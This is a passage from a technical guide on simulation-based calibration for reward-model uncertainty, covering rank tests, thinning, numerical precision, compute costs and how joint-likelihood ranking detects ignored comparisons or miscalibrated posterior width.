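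The method under test must use the same prior as the simulator. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) describes SBC with two models, one that generates the data and one that the analyst fits, and the ranks should be uniform only if the two are the same. To test a mismatch, Talts and colleagues drew regression coefficients with a standard deviation of 10 and fitted a model whose prior had a standard deviation of 1. The ranks of the coefficient piled up at both ends, although the sampling software was working properly.

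### How many simulations and draws

Two sampling errors limit the check's precision. The number of simulations $S$ determines how precisely the tester knows the distribution of ranks, and the number of draws $M$ determines how precisely each rank locates the true value within its posterior. With 100 simulations, the share of ranks in the lower half has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With 100 draws, if the true value is at the posterior median, its rank as a percentage of $M$ also has a standard error of 5 points. Each error is inversely proportional to the square root of its sample size, so reducing one far below the other makes little sense. For a fixed computing budget, Modrák and colleagues therefore expect the best sensitivity when $S$ and $M$ are of the same order of magnitude.

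That advice assumes that each draw takes significant compute, which is often not true for reward models. With the Laplace approximation, nearly all the compute goes into the refit, so there is no reason to keep $M$ small. With an ensemble, the number of members fixes $M$, so the tester can choose only $S$.

The right $S$ depends on the smallest error worth detecting. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of uniformity, measures the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative shares of ranks. At the 5% level, the test rejects uniformity only if that gap reaches about 14 percentage points with 100 simulations, 4 points with 1,000 and 1.4 points with 10,000. Published examples vary a lot. Talts and colleagues used 100 draws with 1,000 or 10,000 simulations, and *Amortized Transport-Map Likelihoods for Hierarchical Inverse Problems with Application to Wetting* (2026) used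 200 draws. The first few fits are worth checking before running the rest, because modelling and computing problems are often severe enough to show up in a single simulated dataset, according to *Simulation-based calibration*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University.

The draws also have to be independent. Samples from a normal approximation are, and so are ensemble members that a developer trains separately. Markov chain Monte Carlo is different, because it produces each draw by modifying the previous one. Neighbouring draws then cluster together, and too many truths land above or below all of them. The remedy is thinning, which means keeping only every $T$th draw, with

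$$T = \frac{N_{\text{samp}}}{N_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{samp}}}{1 + 2\sum_{m\geq 1} \rho_m}$$

Here $N_{\text{samp}}$ is the number of draws in the chain, $\rho_m$ is the correlation between draws $m$ steps apart, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of independent draws that would be equally informative. The tester should compute the correlations for the joint log-likelihood, because the ranks are computed from it. Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, compared three thinning rules on simulated chains and found that the rules gave very similar results. In one example with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring draws, they kept one draw in 18, so 100 usable draws would require a chain of 1,800.

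### Ties and numerical precision

If some draws have exactly the same log-likelihood as the truth, the tester counts the draws with a lower log-likelihood and adds a random whole number from 0 to the number of tied draws. In the two-response example from the first section, the margin can only be +1, 0 or −1. Suppose the true margin is +1, A wins three of four comparisons, and there are nine draws, with five at +1, three at 0 and one at −1. The five draws at +1 tie with the truth and the other four have a lower likelihood, so the rank is a random whole number from 4 to 9. Without the added random number, the ranks would be too low on average even with a correct posterior.

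Ties should almost never occur with continuous weights, so ties in a real reward model usually point to a numerical problem. One cause is multiplying probabilities instead of adding their logarithms. At an average log-likelihood of −0.6 per comparison, the product is rounded to zero in double precision after about 1,240 comparisons. With 62,000 comparisons, the truth and every draw therefore get a likelihood of exactly zero. Any posterior then passes the check, because breaking the ties at random makes the ranks uniform.

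Logarithms solve this without changing any rank, but the sum should be in 32-bit precision or better. Language models often run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which near 37,000 can represent only multiples of 256. For a head with 512 well-determined weights, the log-likelihoods of correct posterior draws have a standard deviation of only about 16, so most of them would round to the same number. Counting the ties in every run is an easy way to detect this rounding.

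### Testing whether the ranks are uniform

A histogram is the simplest way to look at the ranks. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 simulations per bin, which gives ten bins for 200 simulations. If the posterior is correct, each bin should have a 99% probability of holding between about 10 and 32 ranks. However, the number of bins can affect whether the ranks look uniform. Säilynoja and colleagues plotted the same 250 values with 20 bins and with 50. Every bar stayed within its 95% limits in the 20-bin histogram, but some fell outside them in the 50-bin one.

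They recommend the empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF), which needs no bins. For every $i$, the tester counts the ranks smaller than $i$ and calls this number $R_i$. If the ranks are uniform, $R_i$ follows a binomial distribution with $S$ trials and success probability $z_i = i/(M+1)$. A plot of $R_i/S - z_i$ should then stay close to zero. The difficulty is drawing a band that the whole curve stays inside 95% of the time, since a curve has many chances to stray. The solution rests on a statistic called gamma:

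$$\gamma = 2 \min_{i \in \{1,\dots,M+1\}} \Big( \min\big\{ \mathrm{Bin}(R_i \mid S, z_i),\; 1 - \mathrm{Bin}(R_i - 1 \mid S, z_i) \big\} \Big)$$

$\mathrm{Bin}(R \mid S, z)$ is the binomial probability of at most $R$ successes. The inner minimum is the probability of a count at least as extreme as $R_i$, in whichever direction is less likely. The outer minimum is this probability at the most surprising point on the curve.

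Because gamma is the smallest of many probabilities, it often falls below 0.05 even when the posterior is correct. The tester therefore simulates many sets of uniform ranks, computes gamma for each, and uses the 5th percentile, $\bar\gamma$, as the threshold. Suppose there are 100 simulations with 99 draws each, and 70 of the ranks are below 50. If the posterior were correct, about 50 ranks would be below 50, and the chance of 70 or more would be 0.00004, so gamma is at most twice that, or 0.00008. The threshold for 99 points on the curve is at least 0.05/99, or about 0.0005, so the posterior clearly fails.

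Modrák and colleagues plot $\log(\gamma/\bar\gamma)$ as simulations accumulate and count values below zero as a failure. Some of their curves dipped below zero for a while even when the posterior was correct. A tester who stops at the first dip will report too many false failures, so it is better to choose the number of simulations $S$ beforehand.

A more basic complaint is that general tests of uniformity have little power. In *SBC's power, false positive, and false discovery rate*, a discussion on the forum for the statistical software Stan, one contributor explains that such tests spread their sensitivity over every departure from uniformity. A test for one particular shape would be more powerful but would miss the others. Another asks whether that matters, given that ranks tend to depart from uniformity in only a few ways. The first replies that histograms also reveal departures nobody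 predicted, and that running several specialised tests creates a multiple-comparisons problem that is hard to work out.

The tests can differ considerably in power. Suppose the true value lands in the top tenth of ranks 14.5% of the time and in the bottom tenth 5.5% of the time, with the probability changing steadily in between. With 100 simulations, a chi-squared test on ten bins detects this skew about 46% of the time. A test of whether the average rank differs from $M/2$ detects it about 83% of the time, but has no power against ranks that pile up equally at both ends.

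The case for a specialised test is stronger for the joint likelihood than the forum discussion suggests, because there is only one test quantity and the faults that matter most push its ranks towards one end, as the next two sections show. A reasonable plan is to use the average rank as the specialised test and the ECDF band as the general one, each at a 2.5% level, which keeps the total chance of a false failure at or below about 5%. The ECDF band is a good general test because Säilynoja and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the best specialised tests against two of three families of departures from uniformity, and somewhat worse against the third, in which values crowd towards the middle.

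Nobody expects an approximation to be exact. In *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated*, Cockayne, Graham and colleagues (2020) ran a million simulations per setting, enough to detect very small errors, and the Laplace approximation failed at every setting. They and the Columbia blog post both conclude that approximate methods need a measure of miscalibration more than a pass-or-fail verdict. The tester should therefore report the largest gap in the ECDF and the average rank alongside any verdict.

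### Methods without a prior

Step 2 requires a distribution of true reward functions, and many methods don't come with one. An ensemble of fine-tuned networks, for example, has starting weights, an optimiser and a stopping rule, but no explicit prior. Cockayne and colleagues define the test for any learning procedure, meaning anything that takes in a dataset and returns a distribution over the unknowns. The procedure can ignore the prior and need not be Bayesian. The tester chooses a generator, which consists of a distribution of truths and a rule for simulating data, and checks whether the procedure is calibrated against it.

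They tried this check on five programs that solve differential equations and report uncertainty about the solution. Most of them rely on default assumptions that have little to do with the particular equation. On 100 simulated problems, nearly all failed, some because they reported too little uncertainty and others because they reported too much. They stressed that the results depended on the settings they had chosen for each program.

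For reward models, the simplest way to generate true rewards is a Gaussian head on frozen embeddings. This works even when the method under test fine-tunes the whole language model, because simulating annotators only requires a definite reward for each response. The tester can set the head's scale from the agreement rate of real annotators and can generate as many true reward functions as needed.

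With *RewardUQ*'s ensemble of heads, the tester can use a newly initialised head as the truth. The training penalty pulls each head towards its random starting weights, so the distribution of untrained heads acts somewhat like a prior. If the new head's rewards are too small to produce realistic choices, the tester has to scale them up, and the truths no longer match the starting distribution exactly. This works less well for LoRA adapters, whose corrections normally start at zero, so that all members of a LoRA ensemble have the same embeddings before training.

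Existing reward models can also serve as truths. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) similarly trained a single model on several public preference datasets and used it in place of human annotators. There are enough models for a small pool. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) evaluated all the Bradley–Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It left out two models trained by quantile regression because their outputs don't work as rewards in a choice formula, and a tester should leave them out for the same reason.

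A pool gives more realistic preferences than random weights do, but it makes a poor prior. If the true reward function is always one of twenty known models, the correct posterior after 62,000 comparisons puts nearly all its probability on one of them. A method that doesn't know the list can't reproduce this posterior, so its ranks need not be uniform. Picking a model at random for each simulation keeps the runs independent, but the result then applies only to those twenty models. Ten runs with the same true model are not ten independent pieces of evidence about other reward functions. A pool is therefore more useful as a stress test after a Gaussian generator than as a replacement for one.

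Truths can also be close to the fitted model. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) draw them from the posterior given the real data. A later section covers this approach.

### What a failure means

When the method has an explicit prior, a failure means that the simulator, the model in the program and the fitting algorithm don't all agree, but SBC can't show which is wrong. The quickest way to rule out an error in the simulator is to run the check first on a case where the answer can be trusted, such as a head with five weights fitted with a long, well-thinned Markov chain. If that check fails, the testing code is probably wrong.

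When the method has no prior, a failure means only that its uncertainty is miscalibrated for truths like those the tester chose. The reason may be a bad method or an unsuitable generator. How much the generator matters depends on the amount of data. In the earlier example with one unknown number, the prior variance was 1 and the correct posterior variance after nine observations was 0.1. If the tester instead draws truths with a variance of 4, a method that gives this posterior has a mean squared error of 0.13, so its posterior is too narrow for these truths. With 99 observations, the stated variance is 0.01 and the mean squared error is 0.0103, only 3% more.

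In a large reward head, the comparisons determine some combinations of weights well, while others are determined almost entirely by the prior. Ranking by the joint likelihood somewhat reduces the dependence on the generator, because a combination of weights that affects none of the observed margins has no effect on the likelihood. The best protection is to use several generators, such as Gaussian heads at three different scales. If the ranks are skewed in the same direction with every generator, the choice of generator is unlikely to be the cause.

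### What the check costs

The method has to be refitted for every simulation, so the check takes roughly $S$ times as much compute as ordinary training. This is still little compute for a linear head. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences, and with frozen embeddings the language model has to process the responses only once.

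The estimates below assume 62,000 comparisons. For the linear head, they assume 512 weights, ten steps of Newton's method and a laptop that performs $10^{11}$ operations per second. For the other two methods, they assume a language model with 8 billion parameters, 500 tokens per prompt and response, one pass through the data, and a graphics processor (GPU) that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second.

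| Method | One refit | 100 simulations | 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head with Laplace approximation | 3 seconds | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| Ensemble of 8 LoRA adapters | 11 GPU-hours | 1,100 GPU-hours | 11,000 GPU-hours |
| Ensemble of 8 fully fine-tuned models | 17 GPU-hours | 1,700 GPU-hours | 17,000 GPU-hours |

LoRA saves only about a third of the arithmetic, because each training step still runs through the whole language model. It saves more memory, which matters because full fine-tuning of a model this size usually takes several GPUs at once. The simulations don't depend on one another, so anyone with enough hardware can run them in parallel, but the total computation stays the same.

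A thousand simulations are therefore routine for a linear head but impractical for most people who fine-tune ensembles. Twenty simulations of the LoRA ensemble would take about 220 GPU-hours, which is more realistic and enough to expose a gross fault. Using fewer comparisons per simulation also reduces the compute needed, but passing the check on 2,000 comparisons doesn't guarantee passing it on 62,000, because some errors grow with the dataset, as in the earlier example of an ensemble trained without label noise.

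## Detecting uncertainty that ignores the comparisons

If a method ignores the comparisons altogether, the posterior it reports is just the prior. SBC detects this after a few simulations if the tester ranks by the joint likelihood, but never if the tester ranks by rewards or margins alone. Many papers concluded from these failures that SBC could not detect the problem at all.

### Why ranking by rewards alone misses it

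A method that ignores the comparisons takes its $M$ draws from the prior, and the tester draws the truth from the same prior. The truth and the draws are therefore $M+1$ independent samples from one distribution. If they are ranked by any number computed from the reward function alone, such as the margin on one pair, the truth lands in each position equally often. Running more simulations doesn't reveal the problem, because the ranks really are uniform.

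Modrák described a version of this from his own work in a Stan forum thread, *SBC doesn't guard against ignoring (some) data/parameters*. An indexing error made his model skip the last observation in every group, yet the model passed SBC easily. One response was that a program that drops an observation by mistake is no different from a correct program given a dataset without it. That is true as long as the test doesn't use the dropped observation. But, as was also pointed out in the thread, the test can use it, because the argument behind SBC allows the ranking function to depend on the data as well as the parameters.

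Modrák and colleagues later listed six papers from 2019 to 2022, including the one by Cockayne and colleagues, that said SBC could not detect the problem. Some of the confusion came from mistaking SBC for the separate check on averaged posteriors, which a posterior equal to the prior passes trivially. A half-and-half mixture of the prior and the correct posterior also passes that check, and Lee, Nicholls and Ryder concluded in 2019 that SBC could not detect such a mixture either. If half the members of an ensemble failed to train, its posterior would be roughly such a mixture.

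Modrák and colleagues refuted the claim with a model that has one unknown probability, uniform between 0 and 1, and a single yes-or-no observation. The mixture fails SBC on this model even when the tester ranks by the parameter alone, but the failure is small. Their formulas imply that the cumulative share of ranks differs from the uniform one by at most 2.3 percentage points, and the threshold of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test falls that low only after about 3,500 simulations. Ranking by the likelihood gives a gap of 12.5 points, which the threshold reaches after about 120 simulations.

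The old belief that SBC can't detect a model that returns the prior is still common. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) states that such a model would pass any joint calibration test. This is true for the ranking functions it defines, which take only parameters, but not for SBC in general. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) gives the same warning about its own diagnostic, and *GenSBI* (2026), which presents a software library, recommends adding separate tests of whether the posterior is informative. *How to choose a diagnostic tool*, a guide for users of the sbi library, describes SBC as a check on each parameter and doesn't mention the likelihood.

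The reason may be practical. These works belong to a field that fits models to scientific simulators. As Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Simulation-Based Inference*, such simulators can often generate data without providing a formula for the data's probability. Without that formula, a tester can't rank by likelihood, a problem that doesn't arise with a Bradley–Terry reward model.

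### An example with five comparisons

Suppose one of two responses, A and B, is better, and each is equally likely to be the better one before any comparisons are made. There are five comparisons, and each favours the better response with probability 0.75, which corresponds to a margin of 1.10. Only two reward functions are possible, so every reward function drawn ranks the responses either correctly or in reverse.

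If the method ignores the comparisons, half the draws agree with the truth and tie with it. Against the other half, the truth has the higher joint likelihood whenever at least three of the five comparisons favoured the better response. The probability of that is

$$10(0.75)^3(0.25)^2 + 5(0.75)^4(0.25) + (0.75)^5 = 0.896$$

Counting a tie as half a win, the truth beats a draw with probability

$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times 0.896 = 0.698$$

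With the correct posterior, the figure is exactly 0.5. Let $w$ be the posterior probability that the majority chose the better response. The probability that the truth matches the majority's choice and the draw doesn't is $w(1-w)$, which is also the probability that the draw matches it and the truth doesn't.

Ranking by the margin of A over B instead doesn't reveal the fault. The true margin is +1.10 half the time and −1.10 half the time, and so is the margin of every draw, so the true margin ranks above a draw with probability 0.5 and the ranks are uniform. The fault still skews the ranks within each half of the simulations. The true margin favours the majority winner 90% of the time, so it tends to rank high when A wins the majority and low when B does, and the two skews cancel when the halves are combined.

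One could examine the two halves separately. Prangle, Blum and colleagues did something similar in 2014 for another approximate method, inspecting the ranks within subsets of the simulated datasets. Modrák and colleagues found this impractical in most cases, because each subset contains fewer simulations and every extra test adds a chance of a false failure. They instead reverse the ranking in one half, so that the skews add up and the test uses every simulation. The joint likelihood does this in this example because it ranks by the margin of whichever response won the majority.

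Detecting this problem takes very few simulations. When each simulation has many draws, the rank by joint likelihood lands in the upper half about 90% of the time. Twelve simulations then have an 88% chance of giving at least ten ranks in the upper half, while a correct posterior would put ten or more in the same half, upper or lower, only 4% of the time. The test of the average rank from the previous section, run at its 2.5% level, needs about 20 simulations for a similar chance of detection.

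### What the test quantity has to include

Modrák and colleagues prove a general theorem about incomplete use of data. Whatever rule is used to discard information, such as dropping some observations or rounding them all to whole numbers, the correct posterior given the remaining information passes SBC for every test quantity that uses only that information from the data. If the rule discards everything, this posterior is the prior, so the prior passes SBC for every test quantity that depends on the reward function alone.

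The theorem matters for how a tester writes the code. Suppose a mistyped length limit makes the method's data loader discard most comparisons. If the tester computes the joint likelihood from the comparisons that the loader returns, the test quantity has lost the same comparisons as the posterior and the method passes. The tester should save the simulated comparisons before the loader touches them and compute the likelihood from that copy. If the developer discards long responses on purpose, the tester should leave those pairs out of the simulation from the start, or the check will report a deliberate choice as a fault. (Real comparisons that go missing before both the simulation and the fit are a matter for a later section.)

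So the test quantity has to depend on the data, but this doesn't yet say how. A second theorem answers that in principle. Write $q(r \mid D)$ for the stated posterior and rank by its ratio to the correct one:

$$g(r, D) = \frac{p(r \mid D)}{q(r \mid D)}$$

Where $g$ is above 1, the stated posterior gives too little probability, so the truth falls there more often than draws do. The reverse holds where $g$ is below 1, so the truth tends to have a higher $g$ than the draws. This happens on every dataset where the two posteriors differ, so errors on different datasets can't cancel. Modrák and colleagues prove that a stated posterior passes SBC for $g$ only if it equals the correct posterior, apart from differences that have probability zero.

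Nobody can use $g$ directly, because computing it requires the correct posterior. But when a method ignores all the comparisons, $q$ is the prior, and Bayes' rule gives

$$g(r, D) = \frac{p(r \mid D)}{p(r)} = \frac{p(D \mid r)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator is the same for the truth and all the draws in a simulation, so ranking them by the joint likelihood gives the same order as ranking them by $g$. In the first section's table of three margins, dividing the posterior by the prior gives 1.73, 1.03 and 0.23, which are proportional to the joint likelihoods of 0.105, 0.063 and 0.014.

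When the method uses some comparisons and ignores others, the same division leaves only the likelihood of the ignored ones. The joint likelihood also includes the likelihood of the comparisons the method used, so it is closely related to the ideal quantity but no longer equal to it. For other faults, the two are less closely related. The theorem guarantees that some test quantity will expose any given wrong posterior, but that quantity may not be the joint likelihood, so we need experiments to find out which faults the joint likelihood detects.

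### How soon the fault shows

Modrák and colleagues tested the idea on a model with two unknown means. Both have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Each data point is a pair of measurements that scatter around the means with the same variances and correlation. The correct posterior has an exact formula, so they could introduce a known fault and be sure nothing else was wrong. They ranked the truth by each mean, by the sum, difference and product of the two, by the joint likelihood, and by the separate likelihoods of the first two data points.

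The last column of this table, calculated from their design, gives the chance that the truth has a higher joint likelihood than a draw. With a correct posterior, that chance would be 0.50.

| Data the posterior ignores | When ranking by the joint likelihood shows it | Truth beats a draw |
|---|---|---|
| All three points | After a handful of simulations | 0.89 |
| One point of three | After about 20 simulations | 0.63 |
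| One point of twenty | Still only slightly after 1,000 simulations | 0.52 |

When the posterior ignored all the data, every quantity that didn't involve the data passed, apart from brief dips like those a correct posterior produces. The researchers then split the simulations by whether the average measurement was high or low. The ranks of the means were strongly skewed in opposite directions in the two groups, as in the five-comparison example.

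The results for the likelihoods of single points matched the theorems. When the posterior ignored the first of three points, ranking by that point's likelihood showed a larger discrepancy than ranking by the joint likelihood. Ranking by the second point's likelihood showed no discrepancy, because the posterior had used that point correctly. The contrast was greater with twenty points, where the ignored point's likelihood revealed the error fairly quickly but the joint likelihood had barely revealed it after 1,000 simulations.

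A simpler alternative is to check whether the posterior is narrower than the prior, which statisticians call contraction. A tutorial for the R package SBC compares this check with ranking by the log-likelihood, using a model with one unknown mean and ten data points. When the model left out its likelihood, the ranks of the mean showed no problem over 200 simulations, but a plot of contraction and the log-likelihood ranks both did. The tutorial then used a model that ignored half the data. Contraction was high and the estimates clustered around the true values, so nothing looked wrong in the plot, but the log-likelihood ranks still showed a clear failure.

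Contraction can also raise a false alarm, as it would for Helzner's model, whose posterior correctly stayed wide. The joint likelihood distinguishes uninformative comparisons from ignored ones. If the comparisons contain no information, every reward function has the same likelihood, so all the draws tie with the truth and random tie-breaking makes the ranks uniform. The ranks become skewed only if the comparisons contain information that the method didn't learn.

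### Why the number of parameters matters

Ignoring one point in twenty was almost undetectable with two unknowns, but it would be much easier to detect in a reward head with hundreds of weights. The derivation below shows this, assuming a flat prior, enough comparisons for the posterior to be close to normal, and ignored comparisons that resemble the others. Let $\varphi$ be the fraction of comparisons that the method ignores, and let $d$ be the number of well-determined parameters, meaning independent combinations of weights that the comparisons constrain tightly.

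Let $\hat\theta$ be the best fit to all the comparisons, and measure distances in units of the correct posterior's standard deviation. Near $\hat\theta$, the joint log-likelihood is a constant minus half the squared distance from $\hat\theta$. The truth therefore has a higher joint likelihood than a draw if it lies closer to $\hat\theta$.

With a flat prior, the truth varies around $\hat\theta$ with variance 1 in each of the $d$ directions. The draws vary more, for two reasons. The method uses only a fraction $1-\varphi$ of the comparisons, so its stated posterior has variance $1/(1-\varphi)$. Its centre is also the best fit to those comparisons alone, which misses $\hat\theta$ by a random amount with variance $1/(1-\varphi) - 1 = \varphi/(1-\varphi)$. The total is

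$$\frac{1}{1-\varphi} + \frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi} = \frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}$$

The squared distance of the truth is a sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables. The squared distance of a draw is an independent sum of the same kind, multiplied by this factor. The ratio of two such sums follows the distribution that statisticians call $F(d,d)$, so

$$P(\text{truth beats a draw}) = P\!\left(F(d,d) < \frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}\right)$$

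| Fraction ignored | $d = 1$ | $d = 10$ | $d = 100$ | $d = 512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 5% | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.95 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

With 5% of the comparisons missing, the squared distance of a draw is on average about 10% larger than that of the truth. Chance differences between the two distances are much larger than that 10% when there is one parameter, but with a hundred parameters they largely average out and the 10% remains. A test of the average rank at the 5% level needs about 18 simulations for an 80% chance of detecting the fault with a hundred parameters, compared with about 170 for ten and 2,600 for one.

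The formula agrees reasonably well with the case studies, although their prior was not flat. For two parameters, it gives 0.67 when one of three points is missing and 0.53 when one of twenty is missing. The exact values are 0.63 and 0.52.

For a reward model, $d$ can be far smaller than the number of weights. A head with 512 weights has $d = 512$ only if the comparisons determine all of them well. But assuming that the ignored comparisons resemble the rest often understates the effect of ignoring them. If a loader drops every comparison in Japanese and the rest of the dataset contains little information about Japanese responses, the posterior stays close to the prior in the directions those comparisons would have determined, and the error is much larger than one would expect from the fraction dropped.

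A large reward model that ignores all its comparisons should therefore fail almost at once. With an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, the truth's rank among the members can be anything from 0 to 8, so a correct posterior would put the truth above all eight in all three of three simulations with probability 1/729. Three simulations take about 33 GPU-hours at the rate estimated in the previous section. This result would show that something is badly wrong but would not identify the cause, because a posterior that uses every comparison but is much too wide also pushes the truth towards the top. The next section covers errors of width.

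At the other extreme, no realistic amount of computation can detect one missing comparison among 62,000. The omission hardly changes the posterior, so a tester can accept this limitation.

### Likelihoods for part of the data

Between these extremes lie faults such as losing one annotator's work, which can matter a great deal and still make little difference to the total. Modrák and colleagues suggest adding likelihoods for selected subsets of the data when the code that handles the data is complicated. For a subset $A$ of the comparisons, such as those from one annotator or one data source, the test quantity is the same sum restricted to that subset:

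$$\log p(D_A \mid r) = \sum_{i \in A} \log \sigma(m_i)$$

The tester needs no further refits, because the margins are already available.

If the method ignores exactly this subset, the restricted sum is equivalent to the ideal ratio $g$, and the gain in power can be large. Under the assumptions of the previous derivation, restricting the sum to a subset with 5% of the comparisons raises the chance that the truth beats a draw from 0.52 to 0.55 with one parameter, and from 0.69 to 0.95 with a hundred. With one parameter, the number of simulations needed falls from about 2,600 to about 250.

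Each additional subset adds another chance of a false failure. With twenty annotators who each made 5% of the comparisons, the tester could divide the 5% error rate by twenty and test each annotator at the 0.25% level. The one-parameter case then takes just under 500 simulations, still far fewer than the joint likelihood needs. The subsets are no substitute for the joint likelihood, though, which Säilynoja and colleagues recommend in *Posterior SBC* partly because it covers all the parameters in a single test and so needs no correction for multiple tests.

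Subsets also help locate the fault. If the method ignores one annotator and handles the others correctly, only that annotator's likelihood should fail. The others should pass for the same reason that the second data point's likelihood passed in the case study. The subsets should match how the code divides the data, for example by source file, language or training batch. Modrák's original bug skipped the last observation in each group. A single subset of the last observation from every group would have isolated it. The bug would have been harder to detect by checking each group separately, because every group kept most of its data.

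## Detecting uncertainty that is too narrow or too wide

A method can learn from all the comparisons and still report the wrong amount of uncertainty, as the Laplace head does without its weights. This fault is more common than ignoring the comparisons altogether, and ranking by the joint likelihood detects both. If the truth ranks low, the stated posterior is too narrow. High ranks have several possible causes, and a second ranking of the same draws usually distinguishes them.

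### How the width affects the ranks

Under the same assumptions as in the derivation for ignored comparisons, a reward function's joint log-likelihood is below the maximum by half the square of its distance from the best fit $\hat\theta$, measured in standard deviations of the correct posterior. We call this gap the shortfall. Twice the true reward function's shortfall is a sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables, so it has a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom and a mean of $d$.

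Now suppose the stated posterior has the right centre but $c$ times the correct variance in every direction. Twice a draw's shortfall is then $c$ times an independent chi-squared variable, so

$$P(\text{truth beats a draw}) = P\big(F(d,d) < c\big)$$

With one parameter, this equals $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{c}$.

| Width factor $c$ | $d = 1$ | $d = 10$ | $d = 100$ | $d = 512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
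| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.02 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.14 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Replacing $c$ with $1/c$ turns each probability $P$ into $1-P$, so a posterior with $c = 1.25$ and ten parameters gives $P = 0.63$. As with ignored comparisons, the effect grows with the number of well-determined parameters. A test of the average rank at the 5% level needs about 520 simulations to have an 80% chance of detecting $c = 0.8$ with one parameter, about 36 with ten, and a handful with a hundred.

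The chi-squared distribution of the truth's shortfall also follows from Wilks' theorem, a standard result about likelihood ratios. *Bounds for the asymptotic distribution of the likelihood ratio* (2018) gives explicit limits on the error of that approximation and uses logistic regression as one example. The approximation needs many comparisons per parameter. Sur, Chen and Candès (2017), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, proved that it fails when the number of parameters is a substantial fraction of the number of observations. With 1,200 parameters, 4,000 observations and labels set by coin flips, the likelihood-ratio statistic for a single coefficient was about 1.5 times as large as Wilks' theorem predicts.

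A head with 512 weights and 62,000 comparisons is far from that regime, because its ratio of weights to comparisons is only 0.008. If the tester cuts each simulation to 2,000 comparisons to save compute, the ratio rises to 0.26 and the table is no longer reliable. The check is still valid, because a correct posterior gives uniform ranks at any sample size.

### Telling the causes of high ranks apart

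*Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026) gives the usual reading of a rank histogram for a single parameter, in which a U shape means the posterior is too narrow and an inverted U means it is too wide. Ranks of the joint likelihood respond to width differently because the likelihood measures distance from the best fit without regard to direction. When the posterior is too narrow, truths that lie too far out on either side all get a low likelihood, so their ranks collect at the low end of the histogram instead of at both ends.

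This difference is useful because high likelihood ranks can mean that the posterior is too wide, ignores comparisons or has the wrong centre. To separate these causes, the tester can also rank the truth by the margin on a particular pair of responses, which needs no further fits.

Suppose the stated variance is twice the correct one and the centre is right. The true margin then lands in the middle half of the ranks about 66% of the time instead of 50%. A method that ignores half the comparisons also has twice the correct variance, but its centre differs from the best fit by a matching amount. The theorem on incomplete use of data implies that its margin ranks are still uniformly distributed.

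| Likelihood ranks | Ranks of a single margin | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Low | U-shaped | Too narrow |
| High | Crowded in the middle | Too wide |
| High | Flat | Comparisons ignored, or wrong correlations |
| High | U-shaped or tilted | Wrong centre |
| Average near the middle | U-shaped | Too narrow and off centre |

The third row requires one more check, on the ranks for sums and differences of two margins. If the method ignores the comparisons, the ranks are flat for these and every other quantity computed from the reward function alone, but if it gets the correlations wrong, the ranks for some of these sums or differences will not be flat.

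According to *SBC*, a thread on the Stan forum, the `sbc()` function in the rstan package counts the draws above the truth instead of those below. With that convention, "low" and "high" in the table are swapped.

### The Laplace head without its weights

*RewardUQ* omits the weights $h_i$, which are at most 1/4, from the Laplace head's Hessian. The width factor is therefore at most about 1/4 in well-determined directions. At a factor of 1/4, the truth has a higher joint likelihood than a draw 30% of the time with one parameter and 2% of the time with ten. With a hundred parameters, it almost always ranks below every draw.

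The agreement rate among annotators gives a closer estimate. If the first response wins with probability $p$, two annotators agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 1 - 2p(1-p)$, and $p(1-p)$ is exactly the weight. The average weight is therefore

$$\bar h = \frac{1 - \text{agreement rate}}{2}$$

This is roughly the width factor if the weights are unrelated to the directions of the embedding differences. An agreement rate of 59% gives $c \approx 0.21$, and a rate of 92% gives $c \approx 0.04$.

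A multiplier of $\beta = 2$ can correct the head's uncertainty under fairly strict conditions. If the bounds $r \pm \beta u$ are read as one standard deviation either side of the reward, doubling $\beta$ from 1 multiplies the variance by four. This raises $c$ from 1/4 to 1 if every fitted margin is near zero and every direction is well determined. At 59% agreement, the doubled posterior has $c \approx 0.83$, and with 512 weights the truth scores higher than a draw only about 1 or 2% of the time. At 92% agreement, $c$ is 0.16 even after doubling.

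Poorly determined directions have the opposite problem. Suppose the comparisons contribute $s$ to the unweighted matrix in one direction, all with weight 1/4, and the prior contributes $\lambda$. The width factor is

$$c = \frac{s/4 + \lambda}{s + \lambda}$$

When $s$ is nine times $\lambda$, this is 0.33, and doubling the standard deviation raises it to 1.3. When $s$ equals $\lambda$, it rises from 0.63 to 2.5, and where there are no comparisons, from 1 to 4. So a single multiplier can correct the posterior in the directions that people compared most while making it up to four times too wide elsewhere.

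*RewardUQ* sets $\beta$ to 0.5 for this head, not 2. Under the one-standard-deviation reading, that lowers the largest possible $c$ in well-determined directions from 1/4 to 1/16.

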